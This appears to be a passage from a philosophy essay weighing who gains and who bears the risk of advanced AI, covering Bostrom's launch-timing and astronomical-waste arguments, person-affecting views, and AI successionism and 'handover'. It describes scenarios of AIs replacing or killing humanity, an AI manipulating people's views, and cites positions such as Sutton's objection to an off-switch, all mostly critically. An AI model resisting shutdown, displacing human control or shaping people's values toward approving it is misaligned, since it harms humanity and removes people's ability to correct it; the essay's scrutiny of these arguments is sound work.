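People who always welcome another doubling should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while those in the second row should stop within five years. Economists disagree about which row best describes real people, so the same growth and danger can justify either a long gamble or a very short one.

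Longer lives would justify more risk than higher incomes would. In the second row, unlimited income would raise a person's wellbeing from 6 units a year to only 7, so it could justify a single risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%. If AI also doubled the years they had left, the limit would be 1 − 6/14, or 57%. Jones likewise finds that people should tolerate far more danger if AI lowers death rates. To justify a large risk, an optimist must therefore show that AI would extend life, which is harder to establish than faster growth.

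Jones's calculation also assumes that people can switch AI off at the right moment and that the danger then ends. After 4.5 years, businesses and armies might depend on AI, and each country would have a reason to keep its own systems running. If nobody managed to switch it off, the 4% chance of extinction in the second row would rise to 10% after about ten and a half years and 33% after forty.

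## Who would look back on the AI gamble?

The remaining two of the six questions for frontier AI are who bears the risk and who gains. Historians can answer both for an earlier technology by finding out what happened to people. The answers for AI depend on how the gamble ends, which will also determine whether any humans are alive to look back on it.

| Outcome | Who gains | Who bears the loss | Who could look back |
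|---|---|---|---|
| AI goes well | People alive at the time, and later generations | People who suffer during the change or miss its benefits | Both groups |
| AI causes extinction and leaves nothing behind | Nobody | Everyone alive at the time | Nobody |
| AIs replace humanity | The AIs, if they can have good lives | People whom the AIs kill or push aside | The AIs |
| People survive with values that AI has shaped | People whom AI serves well | People who lose control of their future | People who hold those values |

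### The living as the main beneficiaries

In Bostrom's surgery calculation, the people who stand to gain the extra centuries of life are already alive, whereas Kant pictured earlier generations toiling for later ones.

The reversal is clearest if we imagine that developers could launch superintelligence in 2030, or wait until 2060 and make it safer. Someone born in 2100 would inherit the same medicine either way, as long as the launch succeeded. An early launch would mainly help people who would otherwise die between 2030 and 2060, nearly all of whom are alive today. The extra danger from launching early would threaten everything that came afterwards. In this respect an early launch resembles cheap energy from coal, which Gardiner calls a front-loaded good.

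If the medicine worked, many of the people looking back in 2200 would have lived through the launch. They would remember life before the launch and would have existed under either policy, so their approval would be better evidence than that of distant descendants, although they would still be judging a bet they had won.

The gains might be very uneven. Since an early launch suits people who are badly off, Bostrom argues that a policy that gives them extra weight should launch sooner. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. All this assumes that the new treatments would reach them. Suppose that only half the world received the treatments and the other half went on living another 40 years. The average would be

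(0.5 × 1,400) + (0.5 × 40) = 720 years,

and the highest risk worth taking, by average lifespan, would still be 1 − (40 / 720), or about 94%. Yet half the population would face that risk for no extra years at all. Bostrom notes that the leading country and the people behind a successful launch might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions out of his paper. Indians waited generations longer than the British for the gains of industrialization, which is a reason not to assume that everyone would share in these.

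Some people would also deny that the old have much to gain. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. The best launch date would then be considerably later, because the young would have the most to lose. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now go with it. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, though the patients were considering one more year of life rather than a thousand.

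A harder test is to apply the same reasoning to earlier generations. Suppose an inventor in 1900 had offered people a machine with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of letting them all live for 1,400 years. Their expected lifespan would have been 140 years, several times what they could otherwise expect. If they had cared only about expected lifespan, they would have switched the machine on, and there would be a 90% chance that no one would be alive today. People who welcome the gambles their ancestors took therefore have reason to be glad that those ancestors did not decide by expected lifespan alone.

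### When nobody is left to ask

If AI causes human extinction, no human descendants will exist to approve or object. Because of this observer selection, everyone who looks back will have inherited a success, whatever the odds were. Since anyone can predict their approval before the launch, that approval can't help developers tell a safe system from a deadly one.

The people who lost out from earlier technological gambles at least left some trace. Archaeologists can study the bones of vanished hunter-gatherers, and people in neighbouring societies sometimes wrote down what they saw. After human extinction, no humans would be left to do either.

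An optimist might try to correct for this by also counting the descendants who are never born, but there is an old dispute about whether they lose anything.

### Do the never-born lose anything?

On a person-affecting view, never coming into existence is not worse for anyone, because someone who never exists cannot feel deprived. *It's good to create happy people*, which argues against the view, gives its slogan as "make people happy, not happy people".

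Extinction would still be a disaster for the living. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that it would cut off an average of about 40 years from each life then under way. For today's population of about 8 billion, that comes to

8 billion × 40 = 320 billion years of life.

Bostrom compared a loss of this kind with poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who counts only existing people should therefore treat extinction as a very important danger, but not one that outweighs everything else.

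Parfit thought this left out most of what was at stake. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, he compared three outcomes, which were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greatest difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

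In 2019 the psychologist Stefan Schubert and two colleagues put a version of this comparison to members of the public. Most did not judge extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly, but most did when told that the survivors of a lesser catastrophe would build a far better world. People's answers seem to depend partly on whether they are thinking about the future.

The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years. In *The Precipice* (2020), he draws on Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born to argue that extinction would also waste what earlier generations had handed on. This fits Kant's picture well, since the labourers would have put up a building whose last tenants destroyed themselves.

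Bostrom tried to calculate the size of the lost future. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a vast collection of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars and that 10¹⁰ people could live around each. That makes 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for a century, or about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, then every second of delay in settling those stars costs about

10²³ / (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ lives.

If computers could run human minds, he put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

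These figures look like an argument for hurrying, and "astronomical waste" originally meant the cost of delay. (A reference entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, notes that later writers often use the phrase for the cost of extinction.) But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would cost 1% of it, the same as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of losing it all. By the same reasoning, a fifty-year pause would cost

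50 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000005%

of the future, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 20 million.

Bostrom's 2026 calculations, by contrast, rarely favour waiting more than ten years. The difference comes mostly from whose lives he counts. He explains in a preface that he had planned to analyse the timing from the wider perspective too, but set it aside because the paper was already long. Häggström objects to this choice and points out that many living people, himself included, care about future generations. Even an analysis limited to living people could have counted that concern among their preferences.

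The enormous numbers also make some people distrust the argument, though it doesn't depend on them. *It's good to create happy people* mentions a possible future population of 10⁵². Even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of securing that future would add 10²² lives on average, more than a trillion times the number of people now alive. Few of us would let so small a chance decide anything. But even if people never reached other galaxies and only 10 billion were born in each of the next ten centuries, a 1% risk of extinction would mean a billion fewer lives on average, a loss large enough to matter.

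The view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse also faces a logical difficulty, which the philosopher John Broome explained in *Weighing Lives* (2004). Suppose a child could have a fairly good life, have an excellent one, or never exist. If adding the child is neutral, each world with the child is exactly as good as the world without. The two lives must then be equally good, but the excellent one is better for the child. A defender can answer that "neutral" need not mean "exactly as good". For example, someone may rank neither a career in law nor one in music above the other, and still rank neither higher after the law firm offers a slightly higher salary.

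Elliott Thornley's *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* concludes that, if all else is equal, people are required to create others who would enjoy good lives. This doesn't oblige couples to have as many children as possible, because pregnancy and parenthood demand a great deal, so all else is rarely equal. The conclusion matters more in practice when the risk is extinction, because the precautions that protect future people usually protect the living too.

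Parfit and Bostrom can call extinction a great loss without treating people who are never born as its victims. A world that could have contained many good lives would contain none, and this can be bad even if it is bad for nobody. Future people therefore do not bear the risk of extinction in the way that a child born in Niger in 2020 bears the effects of climate change. They could be harmed if AI left them alive in a miserable world, although the non-identity problem complicates even that.

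This creates a dilemma for optimists who defend a gamble by saying that descendants will be glad of it. If the happiness of people who do not yet exist is a reason to take the gamble, the chance that they will never exist must be a reason against it. But if we have no reason to create happy people, it is hard to see why their gladness should be a reason to take the gamble that creates them. Barnett's separate case for faster AI avoids this problem because it relies on benefits to people alive now, but that argument does not involve descendants.

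### AIs as descendants

AIs that replaced humanity could go on to build a civilization of their own, whereas an asteroid could end every possible civilization on Earth. Barnett, who thinks such AIs would matter morally, expects most future friendships, discoveries and moments of joy to happen among digital minds. If he is right, some of the value that Parfit feared losing to human extinction would survive.

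The economist Robin Hanson goes further in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) and calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers now give AIs human tendencies, such as humour, friendship, law and curiosity, and those AIs will pass these on when they help to build new ones. Hanson concludes that fighting AIs out of fear of their strangeness would be an evolutionary mistake.

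He compares this fear to a proposal to stop anyone from leaving Earth, in case people in space one day outnumber those at home and kill them. He argues that it makes no sense to take Earth's side against space people before any exist, because they would be the descendants of people on Earth.

Others in the field hold similar views. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, also compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to switch a child off. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. One attendee, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, disagreed and argued for AI as a tool that helps people flourish.

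If AIs count as our descendants, an optimist can offer their approval as the missing endorsement. But Hanson's point about evolution cannot settle whether people should welcome AI successors, because something can spread without being good. Cultural inheritance is also a weak form of kinship. The Romans learned much of their art and philosophy from the Greeks, yet they killed or enslaved the people of Corinth in 146 BC. And Hanson accepts that once Earth people and space people both exist, it might make sense for each to defend its own side. Eight billion people already exist, and they have an interest in whether anyone builds a rival that could kill them.

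The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will share human values from the fact that developers train them to fit into the human economy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on smarter AIs being more moral. Even an AI that followed a recognizable moral theory might not protect people. If it tried to maximize pleasure, it might decide that humans used too much space and energy and that replacing them with AIs would produce more pleasure, and it could later look back on the result with complete approval by its own standards.

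We also don't know whether AIs have experiences. If they feel nothing, a galaxy full of them would contain no happiness. Barnett replies that AI lives might instead turn out to be worth more than human ones. That is a fair point about how good the future might be, but it doesn't make an AI's statement of approval reliable. An AI trained on human writing can express gratitude whether or not it feels any, and developers can train it to express gratitude or resentment. A single system could also make a billion copies of itself, so we would learn very little by counting the AIs that approve.

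Suppose, though, that the AIs were conscious, kind to one another and glad to exist. If they had killed humanity, their gladness would still not answer the objections of the people they had killed. They would be approving of the outcome as victors, like farmers living on land from which their ancestors had driven hunter-gatherers. Barnett agrees that violence by AIs would be a terrible tragedy for the people alive at the time, but he expects AIs and humans to coexist peacefully.

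A peaceful replacement would be harder to condemn. People might live long and happy lives, choose to have few children and leave the world to AIs, much as every generation leaves it to the next. The AIs would have no murders to answer for. The remaining objections would be that the AIs might feel nothing and that many people might not have agreed to be the last generation.

Some people already approve of AI replacing humanity. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader", a species whose role was to start something else. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas might catch on because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and seeing replacement as noble or inevitable eases that pain. A comforting idea can still be true, but the comfort it gives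 is a reason not to treat its popularity as evidence for it.

### When AI has shaped the judges

The hardest case is one in which people survive and say they are content. Teslo describes a future that many people in San Francisco's AI community call "handover", in which people live comfortably but AI decides where civilization goes. She reports that the writer Scott Alexander would rather let a godlike AI choose that direction, if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, quotes Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Amodei has rejected the idea, but Williams doubts his sincerity.

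By 2150, four generations might have learned from AI teachers, read news that AI selected and confided in AI companions. A survey might then find that nearly everyone thinks their ancestors were right to hand over control. The survey alone would not show whether their approval was sound or a product of the gamble, like the gratitude of the old clown whose father broke his legs.

An optimist can reply that earlier technology shaped every generation's values, including our own. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson argues that cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy. He expects both to change more than fifty times as fast within about a century. If he is right, our human descendants would soon hold values very different from ours even without AI. In a conversation in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, he suggests that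 wealth has already undone some of the values that farming required. He says rich people now live partly like foragers outside work, with more travel, art and sexual freedom, but still accept farmers' hierarchies at work.

This reply is strong, because if approval counted for nothing whenever technology had influenced it, nobody's approval of industrialization today would count. But people who grew up with cars and supermarkets are bound to find a world without them unappealing, so their preference for the modern world is weaker evidence.

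But AI can be used to identify people who dislike it and try to change each person's mind. Steam engines changed how Victorians thought about time, work and distance, but they could not be used in this way. Engels and Dickens also published attacks on industrial society while living in it, and their readers could compare the books with what they saw in the streets. If a few AI systems supplied most of the teaching, news and conversation, people would have fewer independent ways to check what they had learned. AI might also widen the debate by helping people find the best arguments against their own views. The important question is whether people can still hear serious criticism of AI and act on it.

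Carlsmith judges a change in values by whether earlier people would approve of it after careful reflection, which is a better test than whether later people approve. He observes that almost anyone a process creates will be glad it did not create someone with different values. If people accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted to maximize suffering, those beings would be glad too. He therefore asks whether the ancient Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they did not make us more Greek. Aristotle defended slavery, but on a hopeful view, someone could have explained to him why it is wrong, and he would have agreed. Abolition would then count as progress by his standards as well as ours.

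Hanson doubts that reasoning played much part in how values changed, and thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes if they had understood what was coming. Carlsmith, however, has in mind people's considered judgement rather than their first reaction, and many people who would have voted against railways might have changed their minds after seeing fewer famines. But if the Greeks would have remained horrified however long they thought about the changes, Hanson's history is not reassuring. As Carlsmith points out, following their example would mean accepting a future that would horrify us even on reflection.

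The same test becomes harder to apply if people change themselves. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want AIs to replace humanity from those who want humans to become something else, for example by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Someone might approve of each small change just after making it, yet end up with values they would once have found appalling. Carlsmith's question would be whether they would still have agreed to start if they had known where the process led.

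People alive today can ask themselves that question. Many would probably welcome a descendant who never gets Alzheimer's disease, even one with unfamiliar tastes and beliefs. They are less likely to welcome a handover, which Williams says the public strongly opposes. People might change their minds after hearing the best case for it, but its supporters would have to make that case before the handover, while people can still refuse.
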